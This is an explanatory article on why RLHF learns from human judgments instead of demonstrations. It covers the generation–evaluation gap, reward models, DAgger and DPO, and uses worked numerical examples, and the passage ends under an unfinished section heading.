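# Learning from judgments instead of demonstrations: the generation–evaluation gap as a rationale for RLHF

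## Two ways to teach a model, and the case for judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains machine-learning models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. It is best known for turning large language models, which learn from vast collections of text to predict the next word, into assistants that follow instructions. In the older alternative, imitation, people write or perform examples of the desired output, called demonstrations, and the model learns to copy them. Developers of chat models usually use imitation first and then RLHF.

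A judgment here means a rating of one output, or a choice between outputs, by someone who need not be able to produce any of them. It carries far less information than a demonstration, because a choice between two answers specifies only which is better, while a written answer specifies every word. *APReL* (2021), a software library for teaching robots through comparisons, treats this lack of information as a central difficulty and offers ways to choose the most informative questions. Learning from judgments is also more complicated than learning from demonstrations, so using it requires a justification.

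The usual reason for training a model on judgments instead of demonstrations is the generation–evaluation gap (many papers call it the generation–verification gap), which is the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognizing one. A second reason, often given alongside it, is that judgments of a model's own attempts correct errors that imitation doesn't. The two reasons are easy to confuse, and explaining how they differ requires some detail about how each kind of training works.

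### How imitation works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model in training is called the policy when it is viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each input.

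Imitation adjusts the policy so that demonstrations become probable. For a prompt *x* and a demonstration *y* of *n* tokens, training minimizes the loss

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where π is the policy. If the policy gives the demonstrator's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7. Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total, which raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens at the expense of the others. For language models the procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

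The number of demonstrations used is modest. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model built from GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Meta's developers stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 for Llama 2, a family of openly released chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). They computed the loss only on the answer tokens, so the model learned to write answers and not prompts.

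During training with this loss, the policy only continues the demonstrator's text, never its own. The loss also measures distance from the demonstrator's wording, regardless of how much a departure matters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that it does not distinguish making up a fact from choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones.

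### How RLHF works

RLHF replaces the demonstrator with an evaluator, the person who judges outputs. It has four steps: sample, compare, fit a reward model, optimize.

The policy first generates several outputs for the same input, and an evaluator then compares them. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Each pairwise comparison carries little information, but a ranking of nine responses partly makes up for this by containing 36 of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), evaluators watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from video games and simulated robots. They could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent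 scores.

The third step fits a reward model, a model that takes an input and an output and returns a single number, the reward. In language work it is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer. Nobody supplies the right numbers. Developers infer them from the comparisons by means of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under this model, the probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B is

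$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where *r* is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, evaluators should prefer it 73% of the time; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues likened this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

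The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, shifting the rewards so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the evaluator's actual choice. If the evaluator chose A over B, the loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores A one point higher and 1.31 when it scores A one point lower, so training corrects the model more strongly in the second case.

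The formula assumes that human error fades away as the difference in quality grows. But people occasionally slip even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%. This adjustment accounts for random slips, but not for an evaluator who consistently prefers the wrong kind of output. A consistent mistake looks the same as a genuine preference in the comparisons, so the reward model learns both.

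In the fourth step the policy generates outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Here the reward model stands in for the evaluator. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage with no human labels at all. Their algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), but a simpler one, REINFORCE, shows the relation to imitation more clearly. In the form that Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, give in their survey of human feedback for text generation, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

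$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Imitation and REINFORCE both follow ∇ log π(*y* | *x*), the direction that makes *y* more probable, but they differ in where *y* comes from and how it is weighted. Imitation uses the demonstrator's text and weights every demonstration equally, while REINFORCE samples *y* from the policy itself and weights it by its reward. When rewards average zero, a bad sample gets a negative weight and becomes less probable, which imitation cannot achieve directly.

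Left alone, this process would drive the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Researchers call the result over-optimization: measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty grows when the policy gives an output much more probability than the imitation-trained model did, and the constant β sets its strength. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer. Developers can also ask evaluators for new comparisons as the policy changes. Meta collected comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, using its latest models each time, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on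 outputs unlike its training data.

### Two claims

The case for preferring judgments to demonstrations consists of two claims.

Claim 1 is that people can recognize good outputs they could not produce. If so, a model trained on people's judgments can do better than its teachers, whose abilities would limit it if it learned from their demonstrations.

Claim 2 is that judging the model's own samples teaches it about its own errors. An evaluator who sees a mistake in a sample can mark it down. Demonstrations show what someone else did, so they don't address mistakes the demonstrator would never make.

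Either claim could hold without the other. An expert translator teaching a mediocre translation model can write a better translation than any the model produces, so claim 1 gives her no reason to stop writing translations. It may still be useful for her to look at what the model gets wrong. A reader who has never written a poem, by contrast, might rank poems from an old anthology to train a model that wrote none of them. He relies entirely on being able to recognize good poems he could not write, and his rankings don't address the model's own errors.

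The first claim is older than RLHF in its present form. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by robot swarms, where the desired behavior is defined for the whole group and it is unclear what each robot should do to produce it. The expert therefore could not demonstrate the behavior or write down a reward for each robot, but could still watch and rank. In each round, the robot showed a new behavior, the expert compared it with the best so far, and the robot updated its model of the expert's preferences before choosing the next behavior.

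Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they were following the same basic approach, and scaled it up to deep neural networks. The first aim they listed was to solve tasks for which people "can only *recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Their example was a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's, which a person would struggle to control by hand. They also wanted the method to work with teachers who had no expertise and to take little of their time. The method taught simulated robots new behaviors, including a backflip.

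A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They described reward modeling as separating learning what to achieve, which relies on user feedback, from learning how to achieve it, which is left to reinforcement learning. They explained the limits of demonstrations through credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to a good or bad result. People have to solve this problem at least roughly before they can demonstrate a task, and a learner that imitates them will typically not become much better than people are. People who evaluate results don't have to solve it first, because they can leave it to the learner.

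They explicitly listed the assumption this rests on, that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer is no easier than giving it because the evaluator has to work out the answer either way. They argued that the advantage returns once the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

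The literature shifts between the claim that evaluators can judge answers more easily than they can write them and the stronger claim that they can judge answers they could not have written. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the first claim, naming as one of the core intuitions behind preference data that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than generating a good one. This is enough to argue that collecting judgments saves time. An evaluator who could write an answer in an hour but can judge one in five minutes can supply twelve judgments in the time it takes to write one demonstration. But she may still be unable to judge answers that are better than any she could write, and judgments can take a model beyond its teachers only if evaluators can do this.

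*Llama 2* makes the stronger form of the argument, that the writing ability of the most skilled annotators limits a model that learns from demonstrations. The model may still produce answers that even those annotators would not have written, and people can usefully compare two such answers, just as people who are not artists can appreciate and criticize art. It even suggests that RLHF is the fundamental reason language models write better than human annotators on some tasks.

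Their evidence for this was thin. They checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that samples from the imitation-trained model were often competitive with the annotators' own answers. They then moved annotation effort to comparisons and eventually collected more than a million. The finding is a good reason to stop paying people to write answers that the model can write about as well, but it leaves open whether those people can tell a better answer from a merely good one when both are better than what they could write themselves.

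The same passage also contains an argument about noise, which is separate from both claims. Annotators differ a great deal in how well they write, and a model trained by imitation learns the careless answers too, whereas people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers. This argument would apply even if every evaluator were an excellent writer. But comparisons are noisy too, and the labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

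Nobody seems to have announced Claim 2 as a founding principle. Stiennon and colleagues came close in 2020, when they listed as one fault of imitation that the model continues human text in training but its own text in use. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives both claims as advantages of RLHF: annotators can judge outputs that are better than any they could create, and the model learns by contrasting good and bad responses that it generated itself. Lambert says the field makes an important assumption that the best preference data comes from the model being trained or a closely related one, and adds that the need for such data "is not well documented".

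### Two choices that usually come together

Moving from SFT to RLHF changes two things. The training samples come from the model instead of someone else, and the teacher supplies a judgment instead of a better output. Either change can be made without the other, so there are four possible methods.

| | The teacher supplies a better output | The teacher supplies a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else's samples** | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Offline preference training on a fixed set of judged pairs |
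| **The model's own samples** | Correction by an expert on the learner's own attempts | RLHF |

A single sentence can illustrate all four methods. Fernandes and colleagues use the example of a system that translates the Portuguese for "the best food in the world is Portuguese" as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". In SFT, a translator writes an English sentence for the system to copy, without seeing its attempt. In correction, she changes "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is" in the system's sentence. In offline preference training, the system learns from a reader's stored choice between two English versions from other sources. In RLHF, the reader chooses between two of the system's own versions.

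Correction on the learner's own attempts is the least familiar of these to people who know only language models, but robotics has used it for years. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave it a standard form called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In one of their tests, the learner steers a car in a racing game. It first copies an expert's driving. It then drives by itself and makes mistakes, and the expert supplies the right steering for the situations it reaches. Those situations and the expert's actions are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as in effect answering whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done instead. This method lets the learner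 train on situations its own errors lead to without a reward model, but it requires an expert who can drive.

Offline preference training is the opposite case. Its best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that DPO omits the reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO instead directly raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The people comparing the outputs need not be able to write either one, and the outputs need not resemble anything the policy would produce.

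The distinction between the rows is less sharp than it looks in the table. A fixed set of pairs may have come from the policy itself a week earlier. Offline training on those pairs starts close to the lower row and moves toward the upper row as the policy changes. In RLHF, evaluators often judge the model's own samples only indirectly. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between outputs of imitation-trained models, and only some involved outputs of models already trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model scored fresh samples from the current policy throughout, so the feedback the policy received on its latest errors was mostly the reward model's extrapolation from human judgments of earlier models.

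The training formula also doesn't determine whether a method learns from judgments or from demonstrations. For the largest *Llama 2* model, with 70 billion parameters, Meta's developers sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on it much as they would on a demonstration. This counts as learning from judgments of the model's own samples, because the teacher contributed only the selection. The developers then trained the smaller models on the same selected answers, which for those models were demonstrations by a stronger model.

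Claim 1 concerns the columns of the table. If people can recognize what they cannot produce, then for some tasks they can judge outputs (the right-hand column) but cannot show the model what to do (the left). Claim 2 concerns the rows. It predicts that, in both columns, a model learns better from its own samples than from someone else's. If claim 2 is true and claim 1 is false, the best teacher is an expert who corrects the model's attempts, because a correction conveys everything a judgment does and also shows what to do instead. Judgments might still be preferable if they cost less.

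Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. compared SFT with RLHF, which differ along both dimensions of the table, so either claim could explain a win for RLHF. Separating the claims requires changing one dimension at a time. Comparing judged pairs from a fixed source with judged pairs from the current policy, using the same evaluators, would test claim 2. Comparing corrections with judgments on the same attempts would bear on claim 1, but only for tasks on which some expert can write the corrections. Where claim 1 matters most, no such expert exists, so an experimenter has to find tasks whose right answers are known by other means, or make the teacher artificially weak.

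## Theory: when recognizing a good output is easier than producing one

Claim 1 is about people, so no theorem can establish it. But its defenders often appeal to formal results about algorithms and learning. These results help identify the conditions an evaluator would have to meet for the claim to hold.

### Solutions that are quick to check

A reader can check a completed Sudoku by confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. This means looking at each of the 81 cells three times, and it takes no ingenuity. Filling in the grid may take lengthy trial and error.

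The Hamiltonian cycle problem shows how large the difference can become. It asks whether a map of towns and roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through 20 towns only requires confirming that every town appears once and that a road exists for each of the 20 legs. Finding a trip is much harder, because there are about 60 quadrillion round trips to consider. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but on the hardest maps, the work required by every known method grows exponentially with the number of towns.

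Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this contrast precise. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check within the same kind of limit. For the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the certificate is the trip. Every problem in P is also in NP. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) sets out the open question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most researchers believe the answer is no, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

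The Clay Mathematics Institute's popular account, *The P versus NP Problem*, gives the example of a party. A guest who wonders whether he knows anyone there may have to walk around the whole room, but if the host points out Rose by the dessert tray, he can confirm at a glance that he knows her.

The NP argument doesn't carry over directly to RLHF, mainly because an essay has no short certificate. The definition of NP requires a fixed procedure that accepts some certificate for every "yes" and none for a "no", and nobody has such a procedure for essays. Two competent readers may disagree about an essay, and checking a single historical claim in it might take a day in an archive. Formal proofs come much closer, since a program can check every step.

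Even in mathematics, some answers have no known short certificate. If a solver reports that a map allows no round trip, no known method can quickly confirm this in general. Lawyers and programmers often make similar claims, such as that a contract contains no loophole or a program contains no security flaw. A reviewer may have to repeat the whole search to be sure, a difficulty that Leike and colleagues noted for yes-or-no questions.

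P versus NP also concerns worst cases, meaning how the work grows on the hardest inputs as they get longer. Typical inputs can be far easier. Computer programs solve ordinary Sudokus in fractions of a second, for example. A proof that P and NP differ would therefore not show whether the essays and programs that users request are harder to write than to judge. The theory also assumes that the checker never gets tired or makes mistakes.

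An evaluator can compare two outputs without knowing whether either is the best possible. For example, nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that a round trip through a set of cities is the shortest possible, but anyone can add up the lengths of two trips and choose the shorter. The same is true of comparing two essays, except that the evaluator has no measure as clear as length to go by.

### Goals that are simpler than behavior

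A second argument for claim 1 comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring from an agent's behavior what reward it is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000) gave methods for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to know the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

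The reward for a robot in a 100-square maze, for example, might be one point for reaching the exit and nothing anywhere else. The policy has to specify a move for each of the other 99 squares. If someone moves a wall, many of those moves become wrong, but the reward stays the same. A teacher who knows only where the exit is can therefore convey the whole task and leave the robot to work out the route.

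A simple goal makes evaluation easier, however, only if the evaluator can see whether the learner has achieved it. The rule for checkmate fits in a sentence, but a beginner who sees one move from the middle of a chess game cannot tell whether it helps lead to checkmate.

Ng and Russell's methods infer the reward from demonstrations of optimal behavior, not from judgments. The central difficulty was that many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behavior, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards that separate the observed behavior as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

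Judgments can supply some of the evidence that demonstrations lack. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr learned rewards from an expert's scores of behavior that could be far from optimal, changing the expert's role "from a demonstrator to a judge". If she scores a good route higher than a bad one, the reward cannot be zero everywhere. Since she scores whatever behavior she sees, nobody has to perform the task nearly perfectly.

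Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give a modern version of the simplicity argument. They consider questions with many correct answers, where giving any one of them is enough. One could assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set of policies, or only that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a limited set of rules. They prove that the second assumption is strictly weaker when the demonstrator always answers correctly.

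A learner that tries to reproduce a demonstrator's habits has to tell apart demonstrators whose differences don't affect correctness. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each. A demonstrator might use any one, any two or all three of the answers to each question, which makes seven possibilities per question. Even if she chooses evenly among the answers she uses, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible demonstrators, all of whom give only correct answers.

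Joshi and colleagues show that maximizing the probability of the demonstrations, as SFT does, can fail when only the set of rules is limited. They also give a learning method that succeeds. With *m* demonstrations from a demonstrator who is always correct, its error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{R}|}{m}$$

where |ℛ| is the number of possible rules. The number of possible answers doesn't appear in the formula, so a question with a million correct solutions is no harder than a question with two.

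But this method learns from demonstrations alone. A simple reward is therefore a reason to change how a model learns from demonstrations, but it doesn't by itself show that the teacher should stop writing them. The method also guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator. To do better than her, as in claim 1, the learner would need another source of information about which answers are better than hers.

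The simplicity argument has further limits. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, in practice, reward models are usually at least as complex as the policies they train. Littman, Precup, Singh and their coauthors (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, a reward that depends only on the current situation and not on how the agent got there.

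Suppose a document uses the word "color" twice, and either the American or the British spelling is fine as long as the writer is consistent. If the reward scores each occurrence separately, the two consistent versions together have the same total score as the two mixed versions, so the consistent versions cannot both beat the mixed ones. A reward for the whole document can rank both consistent versions above the mixed ones, and reward models for language normally score whole outputs. But the evaluator then has to read the whole document, which gets harder as documents get longer.

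### Imitating an expert or learning from rewards

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman et al., 2025) compares the two kinds of teaching directly. In its setup, a base model may use up to *H* tokens to solve a problem. One learner imitates *n* correct solutions from an expert. The other receives only *n* of the base model's own attempts, with their rewards.

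Each token receives a reward of 0 until the attempt reaches a correct solution, and each token after that receives 1. If *H* is 1,000, an attempt that reaches the solution after 300 tokens receives a total of about 700, and one that takes 900 tokens receives about 100. An attempt that never reaches a correct solution receives 0. The reward therefore favors speed as well as correctness.

The result depends on two properties of the base model. Its attempts at a given problem must vary in reward, which Setlur and colleagues call heterogeneity. It must also have a reasonable chance of producing attempts somewhat better than its own average, which they call anti-concentration. They also restrict the expert to the best policy within a fixed statistical distance of the base model, because models learn poorly from solutions very unlike their own.

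Under these conditions, they prove that, in the worst case, any method that only imitates the expert falls short of the best such expert by at least an amount proportional to *H*/√*n*. A simple method that learns from rewards falls short by at most an amount proportional to *H*/*n*. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, if *H* and *n* are both 10,000, imitation loses about 100 points of reward and learning from rewards loses about 1. If developers increase the token budget and the amount of data together, the gap grows in proportion to √*H*.

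Imitation does badly here because the expert's correct solutions differ in length and style, and the imitator has to reproduce this whole range, including the slow solutions, from a limited number of examples. A learner trained on judgments only has to find out which attempts score above average and produce more like them. In experiments on mathematics problems with language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues varied how heterogeneous the base model's solutions were. Imitation did worse when heterogeneity was high, and its disadvantage grew with the token budget.

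This strongly supports learning from rewards, but it is weaker support for claim 1. Setlur and colleagues assume that someone supplies correct rewards, and they explicitly do not assume that checking is easier than generating. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether people could supply correct rewards for a task they cannot perform. The comparison also changes both dimensions of the earlier table at once, because one learner gets judgments of its own samples and the other gets an expert's solutions. But it gives both learners the same number of examples, so if a judgment costs much less than an expert's solution, the practical advantage of judgments could be larger than the theorem suggests.

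### How accurate a judge has to be

Real judges make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on how rare good outputs are. Suppose a model gives good answers 10% of the time, while human annotators write good answers 20% of the time. Developers can train the model either on the annotators' answers or on the model's own answers that a judge approves. The judge approves 80% of good answers and also some share of bad ones, which is her false acceptance rate.

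Out of 1,000 answers from the model, 100 are good and 900 are bad. The judge approves 80 of the good ones, and the rest depends on her false acceptance rate:

| False acceptance rate | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Share of approved answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 50% | 80 | 450 | 15% |

Even if a judge passes half of all bad answers, the answers that pass are good more often than the model's usual 10%. But the developers would have done better to train on the annotators' own answers, which are good 20% of the time.

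Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are good, *t* the share of good answers the judge approves and *f* her false acceptance rate, then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

If *q* is the share of the annotators' own answers that are good, the approved answers are better than the annotators' answers only when

$$f < t \cdot \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

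With the numbers above, the limit is about 36%. If the model answers well only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 3%. The judge is as accurate as before, but she now sees 99 bad answers for every good one, so even with a small error rate she accepts more bad answers than good ones.

Finding a good answer by judging also takes longer when good answers are rare. In the earlier example, writing an answer took an hour and judging one took five minutes. If 10% of the answers are good, the judge has to read 12.5 on average to approve a good one, which takes about an hour. The annotators need five hours to write a good answer, because only one in five of their attempts succeeds. If only 1% of the answers are good, the judge needs more than ten hours, so writing is faster even if she never approves a bad answer.

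These limits apply to a single round of selection. If the judge's mistakes were independent, further rounds would keep improving the model as long as she approved good answers more often than bad ones. But a judge who wrongly approves a certain kind of bad answer once will probably do so again, and repeated selection favors those answers.

Accurate judgment doesn't help when none of the answers is good. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that generate several answers to a question and then choose one. The chance of choosing correctly cannot exceed the chance that at least one of the answers is correct. If a model is right 10% of the time, ten independent samples contain a correct answer 65% of the time, but this falls to under 10% if the model is right only 1% of the time.

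Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean the difference between how often the samples include a correct answer and how often the system chooses one. This differs from the gap behind claim 1, and a large gap in their sense is a sign of poor judging. They mention that Llama 3.1 8B can match the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on two mathematics benchmarks when a perfect checker chooses among its answers. The smaller model was already producing correct answers, and the bottleneck was identifying them.

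The examples so far divide outputs into good and bad, which makes the problem look harder than it often is. When quality comes in degrees, a judge can reward small improvements before any good output exists. A simulated robot that starts out flailing is unlikely to perform a backflip by chance, but evaluators can prefer the clip that looks slightly more like one. This is why Setlur and colleagues require only that the base model sometimes does somewhat better than its average.

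*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) gives a formula for the expected gain in quality when a judge picks the highest-scoring of several outputs. If true quality and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, the gain is ρ times a perfect judge's. With ten outputs, a perfect judge gains 1.54 standard deviations on average, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gains 0.77. The second judge would need more than 500 outputs to gain 1.54.

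Their tests show that the formula is only a rough guide. In an artificial programming task, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of a perfect judge's result when choosing among 4,096 programs. Language models acting as judges had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 74% when choosing among 32 programs, because they ranked the best candidates well. A judge's average accuracy can therefore be misleading, because the result depends on whether she can recognize the best of the outputs in front of her. For claim 1, these are the outputs furthest beyond what she could write.

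### How much information a judgment carries

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. A ranking of nine responses can carry more, but its 36 comparisons give at most 18.5 bits because many of them follow from the others. Disagreement between labelers reduces the information further. If two labelers agree 73% of the time, as in Ouyang and colleagues' study, and each is equally likely to choose either output, one labeler's choice gives only about 0.16 bits of information about the other's.

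A demonstration carries far more information than a comparison, which carries at most one bit. A token that the policy gave a probability of 0.5 carries one bit, and a token with a probability of 0.1 carries 3.3. At an average of one bit per token, a 200-token answer carries 200 bits. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, which would contain little more than a million bits at one bit each. Its 27,540 demonstrations, at 200 bits each, would contain about 5.5 million.

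Swamy and colleagues note that passing the judgments through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any either.

However, much of the information in a demonstration is useless. Most of the 200 bits specify which of many good answers the demonstrator happened to write, down to her choice of synonyms, and Joshi and colleagues argue that the learner doesn't need to know this. If a policy answers a particular question well 10% of the time, ruling out its bad answers and multiplying the probability of each good answer by ten would make it always answer well. This is a change of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it answers well 1% of the time, the change is still only 6.6 bits.

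So a few bits can be enough to select among things a model can already do, but they add little to what it knows. A medical model that has never encountered a certain drug interaction could learn about it from one written explanation, whereas learning the same fact from approvals and rejections of its guesses might take a very long time. The low information content of judgments is a serious disadvantage when someone can write the explanation. It matters less when nobody can, because the alternative is then no information at all.

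### What claim 1 requires

Claim 1 holds only if the model produces better outputs often enough for evaluators to come across them, and evaluators are accurate enough to pick them out despite their rarity. Both conditions are harder to meet on harder tasks, because good outputs become rarer and a false acceptance rate that was tolerable on easier tasks becomes far too high.

When annotators cannot write a good answer at all, the comparison with their own writing is trivial, since any collection that contains a single good answer beats it. Their judgments help only if they approve good answers more often than bad ones. An annotator who cannot do the task herself may approve a fluent wrong answer as readily as a correct one. The approved answers would then be no better than the model's average, even if judging took her much less time than writing.

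## Learning from one's own errors: three mechanisms and their critics

Claim 2 is that a model learns about its own errors from judgments of its own samples. Defending this claim requires explaining what such feedback changes that demonstrations don't, and researchers have offered three explanations. Imitation doesn't distinguish between the good and bad answers a model already gives, it doesn't prepare the model for the situations its own mistakes lead to, and it may teach the model to assert facts it hasn't learned.

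### Credit and blame

Suppose a model asked a question gives the wrong answer A 60% of the time, the right answer B 30% of the time and the wrong answer C 10% of the time. An expert writes answer D, which means the same as B but uses words the model would almost never choose.

A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits. It raises *e* to the power of each option's logit and divides by the total, so an option whose logit is higher by 1 is 2.7 times as probable. Real models do this for each token, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if the options are whole answers. To make answer *y* more probable, training changes the logit *z* of each option *k* in proportion to

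$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k = y] - \pi(k)$$

where the first term is 1 for the answer *y* itself and 0 for every other option. Imitating D therefore raises D's logit by almost 1 and lowers every other logit by that answer's current probability.

Suppose the model instead learns from judgments, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. As in REINFORCE, *y* is now the model's own sample, and the reward multiplies the change in each logit. The model samples B 30% of the time, and each time B's logit rises by 0.7 while A's falls by 0.6 and C's by 0.1. Wrong samples have no effect, so the average change is 0.3 times these numbers.

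| Answer | Probability | Change in logit from imitating D | Average change in logit from rewarding right samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 60% | −0.6 | −0.18 |
| B (right) | 30% | −0.3 | +0.21 |
| C (wrong) | 10% | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| D (right, expert's wording) | about 0% | about +1 | about 0 |

Imitation lowers the logit of B, a right answer, because the expert phrased it differently. B's probability can still rise, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If D starts at 0.1%, one full step of imitation leaves the model giving A 51% of the time, B 34%, C 14% and D 0.4%. B is more common than before the step because A's logit fell further than B's.

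B's gain, however, didn't depend on its being right, because imitation most strongly suppresses whichever answer the model gives most often. If A had been right and B wrong, a demonstration of D would have caused the same changes, and the right answer would have become less likely. If training on D continues, A, B and C all become rare. One step of learning from judgments leaves A at 52%, B at 38% and C at 10%. Had A been right, that step would have made A more likely instead.

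If developers subtract the average reward, here 0.3, from each reward, wrong samples also update the model. Sampling A then lowers A's logit by 0.12 and raises B's by 0.09, although the average update over many samples stays the same.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, asked why RLHF should be better than imitation and considered two arguments. The first is that imitation penalizes valid answers that differ from the demonstrator's wording. He found this intuitive but not very convincing, since imitation works well in practice. He gave more weight to the second, that demonstrations provide only positive feedback. A careless or hostile demonstrator can leave out the examples that would expose a learner's mistaken rule.

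A learner who sees "cats", "dogs" and "houses" may conclude that every English plural ends in *s*. If the demonstrator never writes "children", nothing corrects this. A learner who can write "childs" and be told that it is wrong doesn't depend on the demonstrator's choice of examples. The argument holds only if the evaluator answers truthfully.

The table probably makes imitation look worse than it is, because it treats the four answers as unrelated. A real model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of each answer, and B and D mean the same thing. Training that makes D more probable may therefore also make B more probable and improve answers to similar questions.

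Unlike demonstrations, judgments can only select among answers the model gives. If B had a probability of 0.1%, the model would need 1,000 samples on average to produce it once, and the average increase in its logit would be only about 0.001. If the model never produced B, every sample would get the same reward and the average update would be zero, even if the evaluator marked them all wrong. Imitating D would still raise D's logit by almost 1, so there is good reason to begin with demonstrations.

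A model's own samples are also not enough without judgments. Swamy and colleagues analyzed a variant of SPIN, a method that treats the expert's demonstration as the preferred output and the model's own sample as the rejected one, without checking whether the sample was good. They proved that, in a simple version, the average update is the same as in ordinary imitation. In the example, if training pushes down every sample equally, it pushes against A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the effects on the logits cancel out. The samples change the average update only if a judgment treats B differently from A and C.

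The judgment can also come from someone who could have written the answer. Goldberg suggests letting the model write its own answer and having another model check whether it means the same as a human-written one. In the example, the checker would compare B with D and reward B. The expert's answer serves as an answer key, and the model doesn't have to copy its wording. This keeps the benefit described in claim 2 without relying on claim 1.

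### Stored judgments and fresh samples

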